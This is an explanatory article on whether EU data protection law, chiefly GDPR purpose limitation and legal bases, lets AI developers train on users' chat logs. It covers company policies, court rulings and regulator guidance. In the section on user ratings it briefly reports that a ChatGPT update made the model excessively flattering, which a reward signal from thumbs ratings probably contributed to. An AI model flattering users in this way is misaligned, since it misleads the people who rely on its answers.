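# Purpose limitation and consent in EU data protection law: can they stop AI developers training on user conversations?

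## What do the EU rules on purpose and consent require, and do they cover chat logs?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers businesses and public bodies, including companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. An American company that offers a chatbot to users in Lisbon or Warsaw has to follow it.

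Two rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most for AI training. The first, purpose limitation, requires a company to collect personal data for purposes it has fixed and stated, and not to reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. The second requires every use of personal data to have a legal basis, which must be one of six grounds listed in the regulation. Consent is the best known of these. Both rules affect AI developers because they keep interaction logs, which are stored records of prompts, replies, uploaded files, ratings and usage data. Developers collect these logs to answer users, and many then want to train the next model on them.

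Under the GDPR, handling personal data is unlawful unless the company can point to a legal ground for it. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that this starting point is unfamiliar to many American lawyers. The United States has privacy laws for particular sectors, such as credit reporting, and leaves many other uses of personal data to general consumer protection law.

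### Where the purpose rule comes from

Purpose limitation predates the web. Hoofnagle and colleagues trace European data protection law to the fair information practices of the 1970s, principles that American officials drew up for computerised records and Europe then applied far more widely. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, included the purpose rule in Convention 108, a treaty that every EU member state has since ratified. By 1990 the European Commission feared that diverging national privacy laws would hinder trade inside the EU, so it proposed a common law. After five years of negotiation, this became the Data Protection Directive of 1995.

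The Directive's wording passed almost unchanged into Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The penalties changed most. Hoofnagle and colleagues note that CNIL, the French regulator, imposed its maximum fine of €150,000 on Facebook in 2017. Under the GDPR, the maximum for breaches of the basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

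The rule also has constitutional status. Article 8(2) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, requires organisations to process personal data fairly, for "specified purposes", and with the person's consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". Article 8 was modelled on the 1981 convention and the 1995 Directive, according to the Charter's official explanations, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reprints on its *Article 8* page.

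That wording gives consent no priority over the other grounds, so a developer that trains on conversations without asking users does not break the law for that reason alone. The EU legislature can amend the GDPR, as the Commission proposed in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package, but it cannot drop the requirement of a specified purpose through ordinary legislation, because that requirement is in the Charter, which ranks higher.

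The rule exists because people decide what to disclose according to who is asking and why, and that decision means little if the recipient can later pick a different use. A controller may also collect only the data its purpose requires and keep it only as long as the purpose requires, so a vague purpose loosens those limits too.

### Who applies the rules

An organisation's duties under the GDPR depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's instructions. When someone talks to a consumer chatbot, the developer is the controller. When a hospital buys access to the same model for its staff, the hospital is normally the controller and the developer its processor. If the developer then trains its own models on the hospital's conversations for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

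Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that investigates complaints and imposes fines. A company active in several countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the one where it has its main EU establishment. For Meta, Google and OpenAI that is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which therefore leads a large share of the cases about AI training. The DPC must send its draft decisions to the other authorities concerned, and if they object and no agreement is reached, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national regulator can act against it, as Italy's did in 2023 when OpenAI had no EU establishment.

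The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. It settles disputes and publishes guidelines, which do not bind courts but are written by the regulators who bring the cases. Its closest guidance on training data is a July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers data that companies scrape from websites, not chat logs, but its starting point applies to both. An organisation that builds a generative AI dataset out of personal data must comply with purpose limitation like any other controller.

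The Court of Justice of the EU is the final authority on what the GDPR means. National courts send it questions, and its answers bind every court and regulator in the EU.

### Three questions for every reuse

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot to help her write to her employer, because she needs leave to look after a sister who has cancer. The developer stores the conversation. Some months later one of its teams wants to put that conversation into a training set. To do so lawfully, the developer has to answer three separate questions:

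1. Had it specified training as a purpose by the time it collected the conversation?
2. If it had not, is training compatible with the purpose for which it did collect the conversation?
3. Which legal basis covers the training?

Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the others. A developer may have a legitimate interest in improving its models and still break the rules because it never told users about training. It may also announce training clearly but have no legal basis for it.

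Much depends on whether the privacy notice named training when the woman signed up. If it did, training is one of the original purposes, so the developer doesn't need to show compatibility, only that it described the purpose precisely enough. If the developer added training later, it has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which lists several factors, starting with the link between the old purpose and the new one. The test is unnecessary if she gives fresh consent to the new use. In principle, it is also unnecessary for scientific research or statistics, which Article 5(1)(b) treats as compatible if the controller applies certain safeguards.

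PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from an EU-funded research project on data protection, advises developers who use one dataset for training, validation and deployment to treat these as steps with distinct purposes. Under this advice, a developer can't avoid the problem by treating training as part of running the chatbot. The guidance is several years old and has no legal force, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since answering the woman's question and improving a model for other customers are plainly different aims.

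### The six legal bases

Article 6(1) contains a closed list, and a controller needs at least one entry from it for each purpose:

- Consent: the person has agreed to the use for one or more specific purposes.
- Contract: the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps the person has asked for before signing one.
- Legal obligation: the controller needs the data to comply with a law.
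- Vital interests: the use is necessary to protect someone's life.
- Public task: the use is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority.
- Legitimate interest: the use is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or someone else, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

A private company training a commercial model usually has only three possible legal bases: consent, legitimate interest and contract. The training isn't needed to protect anyone's life or required by law, and private developers rarely have an official task.

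A developer generally cannot rely on its contract with users to justify training, because the processing must be necessary for that contract. The chatbot has to process the woman's prompt to draft her letter, so the contract covers that, but it can draft the letter without training on the conversation. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on this ground only where the processing is objectively indispensable to something the contract promises the user. It is not enough that the processing is useful to the company or mentioned in the terms of service that every user accepts. The EDPB had already taken the view, in 2019 guidelines on online services, that improving a service is generally not necessary for providing it. The contract can cover training when training is the service, as when a novelist pays for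 a model tuned to her own manuscripts.

This also limits how far a developer can rely on recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble, under which a compatible reuse needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed collection. The original basis must still cover the new use, even though the recital could be read generously to let a developer that passes the compatibility test skip the question of legal basis. A contract to answer questions does not cover training.

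A company that obtains consent to one use of personal data must still follow the remaining rules. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that the basic principles in Article 5, including purpose limitation, continue to apply after a person has consented. They also describe the law as sceptical of take-it-or-leave-it consent. Much of that scepticism comes from Article 7(4), which requires anyone judging whether consent was free to take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. Article 7(4) was among the provisions before the Court in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), a dispute over Facebook's use of personal data for advertising.

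Article 9 also prohibits the use of special category data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception such as explicit consent applies. This covers the woman's message about her sister's cancer, which is health data.

### Why a conversation is personal data

Most chat logs are clearly personal data. The developer stores them under an account with an email address, and often with payment details and an IP address, so it knows or can find out who wrote them.

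Chat logs can still be personal data after the account details are deleted, because the GDPR's definition covers people who can be identified indirectly. CNIL's short guide *Personal Data* gives the example of a statement that the son of the doctor at a certain address in Montpellier does badly at school. It contains no name, but anyone in the neighbourhood could work out who the boy is. People often give chatbots this kind of detail. A request for help with a CV describes a career, and a request for medical advice may include an age, a town and a rare condition.

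The Montpellier sentence is also about someone other than its author, as is much of what people type into chatbots, such as complaints about a manager, a partner's messages pasted in for interpretation, or a sister's diagnosis. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so the user generally does nothing unlawful, but the exemption does not cover the company that stores the conversation.

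The EDPB recently dealt with a similar case. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google's parent Alphabet to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising it. In a letter to the Commission, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), wrote that the law's duty to anonymise concerns only the person who typed the search, and that the GDPR still applies in full to other people's data within the queries. Talus added that the Board's comments were highly contextual and might not transfer to other cases, but that caution concerns the anonymisation measures. The point about other people follows from the definition of personal data, and it applies to chat logs at least as well as to search queries, because people write much more about each other in conversations than in searches.

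This is a problem for developers that rely on consent, because the user cannot consent for the sister in Lyon. She never opened an account, saw a privacy notice or had a setting to switch off.

### Pseudonymised logs after *EDPS v SRB*

Developers commonly say that they separate conversations from user identities before training. The legal term for this is pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with a code and keeping the key separate. Whether pseudonymised data is still personal data was disputed for years, and the Court of Justice ruled on the question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

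The case began after the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the winding-up of Spain's Banco Popular in June 2017. The SRB later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It checked their identities, then sent some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the losses. Several shareholders and creditors complained to the EDPS that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their data. The EDPS agreed, but the General Court annulled its decision. The Court of Justice then set aside that judgment and sent the case back to the General Court. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

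The Court of Justice held that a person's opinions are necessarily closely linked to that person because they express their thinking, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). A regulator therefore need not analyse the content, purpose or effect of opinions before concluding that they relate to their author. Chat logs are full of opinions, so it would be hard to argue that a user's remarks about politics or a marriage do not relate to the user.

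The Court of Justice of the EU also held that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The SRB held the information that linked comments to names, so for the SRB they remained personal data. For Deloitte they might not be, provided it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking against other information. A developer that swaps account numbers for random codes but keeps its user database is in the SRB's position, so the logs remain personal data in its hands. An outside firm that rates conversations for the developer could argue that it is in Deloitte's position, but it would often be able to identify users by cross-checking the employers, towns and relatives named in their chats.

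Finally, the Court held that the duty to inform people applies when their data is collected and is judged from the collecting organisation's point of view, even if the data would no longer be personal in the recipient's hands. The Court's reasoning, which also fits the purpose rule, was that people need the information in advance to decide whether to hand over their data. Where an organisation relies on consent, its validity depends partly on whether people had the information first. A developer must therefore tell people who will receive its logs, even if it removes the names before sending them.

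The GDPR stops applying to chat logs only if the developer anonymises them so thoroughly that neither it nor anyone likely to receive them can reasonably identify a person. Free text makes that difficult. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB called even records of which search results people click "highly unique", and a long conversation reveals much more than a series of clicks.

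Regulators are still working out when data counts as anonymous. In July 2026 the Board published a draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), to replace guidance from 2014. According to the law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft adopts the Court's relative approach, so anonymity depends on who holds a dataset and what they can realistically do with it. The Commission had put its own reading of the judgment into the Digital Omnibus. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026), the EDPB and the EDPS criticised that reading, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, rejected it in February 2026. This dispute matters most to companies that receive data from others. A chatbot developer that keeps both the conversations and the accounts they came from holds personal data under any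 of these readings.

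## What do AI developers collect from users, and what do they use it for?

When the woman in Lyon asks a chatbot to help with her letter, the developer stores the letter and a record of who she is, roughly where she is, which device she is using and how she rated the reply. The company needs some of this to answer her. It also uses the same data for several other purposes, and privacy notices tend to describe most of them with the word "improve".

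### What goes into the log

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), last updated in August, gives a fairly typical list of the data a developer collects. OpenAI stores prompts and whatever comes with them, including files, images, audio, video and data from connected services. It records the IP address, browser, device and time of each request, the features a person uses, and when they rate a reply. It holds all this alongside their name, date of birth and payment details. Users who connect their phone contacts also share other people's details, because OpenAI uploads the address book and tells the user if a contact signs up later.

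Chatbots that act on a user's behalf produce much larger logs. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, lists "model thinking steps", the intermediate steps its model takes, among the data Google collects. On phones, Google may also collect contacts, installed apps, and call and message logs. When Gemini carries out tasks in a remote browser, Google processes screen captures and the cookies that log the user in to websites. When Gemini places an order through an Android app, it takes screenshots of whatever the app displays. If the user has left the "Keep activity" setting on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services.

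Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) shows the same trend. In July the company added details about the data it receives when its chatbot, Claude, carries out long tasks or works with other companies' apps.

People choose the words they type into a prompt, but they don't choose line by line what an agent reads in their inbox or captures from their screen. With an agent, they make only one decision of the kind that purpose limitation protects, and it covers a great deal of material they haven't looked at.

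### What developers take out

Developers describe several ways of separating logs from users' identities. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It stores the user's location only as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. OpenAI says it may de-identify personal data and then use it for research and new features.

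*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six American developers. Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers, email and postal addresses, account identifiers and sensitive data from chats before training, and blurred faces in images. None of the other five described filtering of this kind for users' chats, although some may do it without saying so.

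Deleting an account number is easy, but removing personal details from the text is harder. The letter from Lyon still mentions a sister, a cancer diagnosis and an employer. King and colleagues cite a 2025 press investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from chats they were shown.

De-identification is meant to protect users, but it also makes their conversations harder to delete, because the company has detached the conversations from their accounts. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, except for data it has already de-identified after the user allowed training. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

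### From the log to the model

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that "improvement" usually covers training future models, adjusting them after their main training, building safety systems, and ordinary product analysis. The first two involve several technical steps, and conversations are used differently in each.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most text. The developer feeds a new model a huge amount of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next fragment of text more accurately. This writing can include chats, although far more of it comes from web pages, books and code. In their notices, OpenAI and Google refer only to training models and don't distinguish pretraining from later stages, so users can't tell whether their conversations are used in pretraining.

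Supervised fine-tuning trains a text predictor to answer questions. The developer pairs prompts with good replies and trains the model to produce replies like them. Google describes a version of this in its notice, in which human reviewers assess whether Gemini's response was poor, inaccurate or harmful, then suggest a better one. Google uses the suggestions to improve its models.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still one of the clearest public accounts of how user prompts become training data. The prompts came mostly from people trying earlier models on OpenAI's website, who saw a notice that the company might train on their data. OpenAI excluded prompts from customers using its models in live products, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered personal details out of the training set. About 40 contractors then wrote example replies for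 the fine-tuning set, which contained about 13,000 prompts.

The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training adjusts the scores to bring these probabilities closer to the choices people made. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model writes new replies to stored prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to write replies that score higher. For this step the developer needs only the user's half of the conversation, since the model writes its own replies.

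Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce similar data without paid raters. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that an added reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings had probably contributed. Companies collect the conversation along with the rating because a rating is of little use without the text it refers to. OpenAI reserves the right to train on the whole conversation that a user rates. When a user rates a response, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads and connected-app data in them.

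Developers also use logged prompts to build evaluation sets for comparing one model with the next. Real prompts are valuable here because invented test questions tend to be tidier than what people type. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of the training set, since a model can do well on examples simply by having seen them in training. Evaluation doesn't change the model's weights, but the developer has to store the same prompts for as long as it wants comparable results. A person who reads "we train on your chats" probably wouldn't realise that developers also use them for testing.

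Safety classifiers are smaller models that flag messages on topics such as weapons or fraud. Developers need examples of real misuse to train them, so they tend to exempt these examples from opt-outs. Anthropic says in its help article *Is my data used for model training?* that it may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of training. Google lists updating safety classifiers among its legitimate interests.

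Aggregate research studies how people use a product in general. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in late 2024. Claude reads individual conversations and extracts attributes such as topic and language. Clio then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and analysts see only the remaining groups, not the chats. Anthropic applied it to a million conversations and found that coding was the most common use. The results contain little or no personal data, but Claude has to read the woman's letter in full to produce them, and that reading is processing under the GDPR.

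How long developers need to keep chats depends on the use. Researchers studying usage can discard each chat once they have extracted its attributes, but developers may need to reuse the same evaluation prompts for years. When Anthropic extended its retention period to five years in 2025, it argued that models take years to develop. That is a reason to keep training data, but not to keep data for the other purposes that companies call improvement.

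### Two studies of the companies' policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers. They collected the companies' main privacy policies as of May 2025 and the sub-policies and help pages linked from those policies or from the chat interface, 28 documents in all. They coded these by hand, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. They took most of the categories from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to all six companies, took a few from the GDPR, and added some for AI training.

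All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is a notice in the chatbot's interface, because its written policies did not mention AI training. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI retained some or all chats indefinitely. Four developers appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only for teenagers who had opted in. King and colleagues also found that the main privacy policy was almost never complete. They needed six documents to establish what OpenAI did with a chat.

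The study's finding about the default is its firmest. Some finer points are less certain because its tables and text do not always match. The text lists both Google and Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, but the table lists one for Google. The text also lists OpenAI as training on uploaded files, which the table marks as unspecified. In OpenAI's case, "indefinitely" meant that the company set no time limit on keeping chats, though users could still delete them.

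The study's reliance on Californian law matters for EU readers. The CCPA gives people rights over data that companies have collected, such as rights to delete it or stop its sale, but it does not require a company to have a legal basis before collecting anything. The study therefore mostly measures disclosure. King and colleagues put a full GDPR analysis outside their scope, but they noted that every company whose policy mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest.

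Developers also treated European users differently from American ones. King and colleagues found that Meta described no clear way to opt out of training. In April 2025, however, Meta had announced that it would train on EU adults' public posts and their questions to its assistant, and had offered them a form to object. When Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on consumer data, it excluded users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for the time being.

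Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, made a similar comparison from a European perspective. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and used policies, help pages and interfaces captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. Neither he nor the Stanford group audited what happens inside the companies, so both studies show what developers reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

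Christakis also found training on consumer chats by default. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, his summary for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes the overall picture as "structural opacity" rather than abuse. Several of his examples concern opt-outs that do less than they appear to. At OpenAI and xAI, clicking a thumbs button allows the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. DeepSeek mentioned a right to opt out but did not clearly show where to exercise it. X, the social network through which many people reach Grok, revised its terms in January 2026 so that it may use prompts and replies "for any purpose", which Christakis thinks undercuts the privacy setting it also offers.

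### What users are told now

The table below covers consumer accounts at three companies. The dates show when each company last updated its policy. Where the notices do not describe the settings, the table lists them as Christakis recorded them in February.

| | OpenAI, ChatGPT (August 2026) | Google, Gemini (October 2026) | Anthropic, Claude (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Training on | Training on while Keep activity is on | Training switch on |
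| Way out | Data controls in settings, or Temporary Chat | Turn off Keep activity, or use a temporary chat | Privacy settings, or an incognito chat |
| Cost of opting out | None stated | No saved history; some connected apps and agent tasks stop working | None stated |
| Still usable after opting out | Conversations the user rates | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats | Chats flagged for safety |
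| Retention | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep activity off; up to three years if reviewed | Five years with training on; otherwise 30 days in back-end systems |
| Purpose as worded | "To improve and develop our Services and conduct research" | To "provide, maintain, improve and develop" products and machine-learning technologies | "To improve Claude" |

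OpenAI and Google both tell EU users that they rely on legitimate interest for training on chats, but they ask for consent in some other cases. OpenAI asks users of its free and cheapest plans for consent before it uses their past chats to personalise advertising, but not before it trains on the same chats. Google asks for consent before it uses recordings of spoken conversations to improve its services, but the written transcripts fall under Keep activity, so it trains on them by default.

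OpenAI also lists analysis of how people use its services under the same heading as answering their questions, and gives performance of a contract as the legal basis for both. The Court of Justice reads that basis narrowly, so it is hard to see how general usage analysis is indispensable to a request such as drafting a letter. OpenAI adds the words "where necessary", but readers have to work out which analysis qualifies.

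Google puts the most pressure on users to allow training. Its Keep activity setting controls training, but also chat history, access to apps such as Google Workspace, and the remote browser. Someone who wants Gemini to carry out tasks on the web therefore has to leave on the setting that permits training. Turning it off does not stop all use of chats, because Google says its settings do not control the use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

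Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its purpose after collecting the data. Until September 2025, it did not train on consumer chats unless users had opted in or sent feedback, or the chats had been flagged for safety. It announced the change in August, and a pop-up gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training (Anthropic, 2025). After that date, they could not continue without choosing. The switch to allow training was on by default. Anthropic describes this as using chats "if you choose to allow us to", which sounds like consent, but it is doubtful that a preset switch can provide consent under EU law.

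The change covered new chats and old ones that a user resumed. If someone with training switched on reopened a conversation from the previous spring, it became available for training, even though Anthropic's policy when the conversation began was not to train on such chats. For users who left training on, Anthropic also extended back-end storage from 30 days to five years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, however, a chat that a user deletes leaves the back-end systems within 30 days. Deletion does not undo training already done.

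According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the July 2026 update again expanded the data that Anthropic may process for model training, adding what people say in the company's research surveys and interviews.

Other companies follow much the same pattern. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, began training on EU members' profiles and public posts in November 2025, also on the basis of legitimate interest. It excludes private messages, and members can opt out by turning off a setting. Mistral, a French developer, has been subject to the GDPR since its founding. Like its American rivals, it trained by default on chats from its free and individual paid plans in 2025, with an opt-out in the account settings.

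### Business and API accounts

The practices above apply to consumer accounts. Developers normally don't train by default on data from organisations that pay for a business plan or use a model through an API (a connection that lets their own software send prompts to the model). OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content from API and other business customers, which falls under their contracts, and King and colleagues found that OpenAI excluded organisations' data from training unless they opted in. Anthropic's consumer terms do not cover its Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform. Google covers work and school accounts separately in its *Generative AI in Google Workspace Privacy Hub* (2026).

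King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. A lawyer's prompts get more protection when she types them at work than when she asks about her own divorce at home. The law partly explains the difference, because a developer that handles a hospital's chats as a processor cannot simply use them for its own purposes. Commercial pressure probably matters as much, since few companies would send confidential documents to a supplier that trained on them by default.

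However, OpenAI notes that the administrators of a business account may be able to read what employees write. Anthropic also no longer lets business customers avoid retention entirely. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform where it offers those models, including the API, so that it can review the conversations for safety (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic chose that purpose itself, regardless of its customers' wishes, which makes it harder to describe the company as merely following their instructions.

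## Is "training AI models" a specific enough purpose?

Developers' privacy notices mostly present training as a way to improve the service. European regulators have treated "improving" as too vague a purpose since at least 2013, so a developer that wants to train on conversations has to describe what it is doing more precisely, though regulators and lawyers disagree about how precisely. The hardest case is a general-purpose model, which a company trains for many tasks, including some it did not list in advance.

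### The 2013 test

The fullest account of the rule is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, the committee of national regulators that the EDPB replaced in 2018. The opinion interprets the 1995 Directive, but the GDPR kept the same words, and the EDPB still relies on the opinion.

Under both laws a purpose must be specified, explicit and legitimate. To be specified, it must be detailed enough to show which kinds of processing it does and does not cover, and to let a regulator check whether the company complies. The Working Party gave four examples that usually fail without more detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". Phrases like these name a benefit or a department but don't describe the processing. For example, a company could improve its users' experience by making a page load faster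 or by reading their messages.

The company has to settle the purpose by the time it collects the data. The Court of Justice confirmed this in February 2022, in a case about a Latvian tax authority that wanted a classifieds website to hand over data on people advertising cars.

A purpose is explicit if the company has expressed it clearly enough that its staff, its contractors, the regulators and the people concerned all understand it in the same way. "Training" does not easily meet this standard. To an engineer it means adjusting a model's weights. A user may think it means that the chatbot will remember her, or that strangers will read her messages, which they may do if the company uses human reviewers.

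A legitimate purpose must be lawful in the broadest sense, so it must also comply with employment, consumer and anti-discrimination law. The Working Party's example of an illegitimate purpose is using a shop's loyalty card data to charge customers different prices according to their ethnicity. Building a language model is a lawful business, so the dispute over training is mostly about whether the purpose is specified and explicit.

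How much detail a company must give about its purpose depends on its situation. In the Working Party's examples, a boutique that posts a paper catalogue to its 200 customers need only tell them that it will use their addresses for nothing else. A large retailer that sells across Europe and uses complex analytics to tailor its offers must explain how it processes the data and disclose the criteria it uses to profile customers. The Working Party also asked for extra care from websites that serve people of many cultures and from companies that run several services. The provider of a chatbot that has millions of European users, some of them teenagers, and also searches the web and operates a browser needs to give the same kind of detail as the retailer.

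Companies may group related operations under one overall purpose. Handling a claim for a social benefit, for example, includes checking the claimant's identity, their eligibility and the records of other agencies. "Model development" could similarly cover fine-tuning, reward modelling and evaluation, since all three serve the same product. But the Working Party warned against using one broad purpose to justify operations only remotely related to it, and personalised advertising would be hard to bring under model development.

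A company cannot use data as it likes just because it described its purpose badly. Regulators reconstruct the purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have understood, and they can ban the processing. The Working Party added that a notice carefully drafted by the company's lawyers does not fix the problem if it misleads people. It discussed a bank whose terms say it will use clients' data to provide the services they request, tell them about other services and prevent fraud. The first purpose is clear enough, but the Working Party found the other two too general to be a useful specification, and doubted that listing them in the terms gave the bank any more room to reuse the data.

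### Vague wording since 2013

Later guidance has mostly repeated this approach. *The GDPR fundamental principles*, from the Swedish regulator IMY, rejects IT security, future research and improving users' experience as "far too broad" to be purposes on their own, because people cannot judge from them what the processing might involve.

In 2018 the Working Party issued guidelines on transparency, which the EDPB endorsed. Morgan Lewis' *GDPR* (2018), a law firm's summary, reports that companies should avoid qualifiers such as "may", "might" and "often". The guidelines reject "We may use your personal data to develop new services", because readers can't tell what the services are or how their data will help develop them. They reject "for research purposes" for similar reasons. OpenAI's stated purpose, to improve and develop its services and conduct research, resembles both phrases, although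 its notice and help pages add detail.

The same guidelines give an example of a company stating an improvement purpose properly. The company tells visitors that it will keep information about their recent visits and how they move around its website, so that it can understand how people use the site and make it more intuitive. Visitors learn which data the company will use, what it will do with them and what it hopes to achieve.

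Users may learn little from wording that satisfies a regulator. Biega and co-authors (2023) interviewed 23 European users about six purposes common in privacy notices, such as "Statistics and Analytics" and "Performance and Functionality". Most of the descriptions lacked the information participants wanted. The study was small and did not cover AI training, but "model improvement" is the same kind of phrase as "Performance and Functionality" and describes a process fewer people understand.

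### CNIL's test for general-purpose models

The French regulator, CNIL, has published unusually detailed instructions for AI developers. According to its *AI system development* (2026), they cover systems that keep learning from usage data, so they apply to chat logs as well as to text from the web.

The easier case is a system with one known use. CNIL gives the example of an organisation that photographs passengers on trains to train software that measures how crowded the trains are. If measuring passenger numbers is a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, so is developing the software to do it. Development and use are still separate operations, and the organisation must work out the legal basis, the retention period and what to tell passengers for each.

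The developer of a general-purpose model has no single use to name as its purpose. CNIL accepts the stated purpose only if it covers both the type of system and the functions and capabilities that are technically feasible. The developer must list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee during development, but it does not have to predict every application. A capability that nobody foresaw and that appears after training should therefore not make the stated purpose defective.

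One wording that is specific enough is the development of a large language model able to answer questions; generate emails, reports and computer code; translate, summarise, correct and classify text; and analyse feelings. "Development of a generative AI model" is too vague because it omits the model's capabilities. "Development and improvement of an AI system" omits both the type of system and its capabilities, and it is close to what several chatbot companies tell their users.

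The accepted wording fits almost every commercial language model, and CNIL ends its list of capabilities with "etc.". The two-part test can also exclude a more informative description while allowing a less informative one. CNIL rejects "Development of a model to identify a person's age" because it doesn't name the type of model. Yet someone whose photograph or voice is used to train that model would learn more from this phrase about how the technology might affect her than from the approved description of a language model. Adding "computer vision" would fix the omission but teach her little.

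CNIL also recommends that developers name the riskiest capabilities they foresee, any functions they have excluded by design, and the conditions in which people will use the system. These optional items could limit a developer more than the compulsory ones. For example, a company that states its classifier has no categories for emotions has ruled out a use that people might object to.

CNIL has sometimes stated its position more loosely. According to the National Law Review, CNIL said in a press release that purpose limitation applies flexibly to general-purpose systems, and that developers may describe only the type of system and illustrate its main potential functions, which is less demanding than listing all the foreseeable ones. Under the January 2026 summary, developers are again asked to state the type of system and its technically feasible capabilities.

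Scientific researchers may start with a less precise purpose and fill in the details as the project goes on, because they often cannot state their whole objective at the outset. AI companies often describe themselves as research organisations, but CNIL expects privately funded projects to meet several criteria together: new results, original ideas, an uncertain outcome, a systematic method, and findings that others can reproduce or apply elsewhere. A laboratory that publishes a paper on training models with less data could meet these criteria, but routine fine-tuning of a commercial chatbot, with results that the company keeps to itself, probably would not.

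### The EDPB, Germany and the United Kingdom

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) deals with the purpose of training in a single paragraph and leaves compatibility aside, because the Irish DPC's questions were about anonymity, legitimate interest and the consequences of unlawful training.

That paragraph quotes the 2013 test and says regulators should expect "a certain degree of detail" about each stage of development, along with an explanation of how the details inform the purpose. A developer might describe the type of model, its expected functions and anything already known about its deployment, such as whether the developer will use it internally or sell it, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce.

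CNIL requires developers to state the model's type and capabilities, and treats stating its conditions of use as good practice. The EDPB gives all three as examples of the detail a developer could provide, but holds that some of the context of deployment should already be clear even when the final use is not. A chatbot company usually knows that context, because it trains on its users' conversations to build the next model for the same chatbot.

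The EDPB's opinion lists developing a conversational agent to assist users among the interests that may be legitimate. But the EDPB distinguishes an interest, which is the broader benefit a company expects from processing data, from a purpose, which is the aim of the processing itself. A regulator can therefore accept that a company has a legitimate interest in building a chatbot and still find that it has described its purpose too vaguely.

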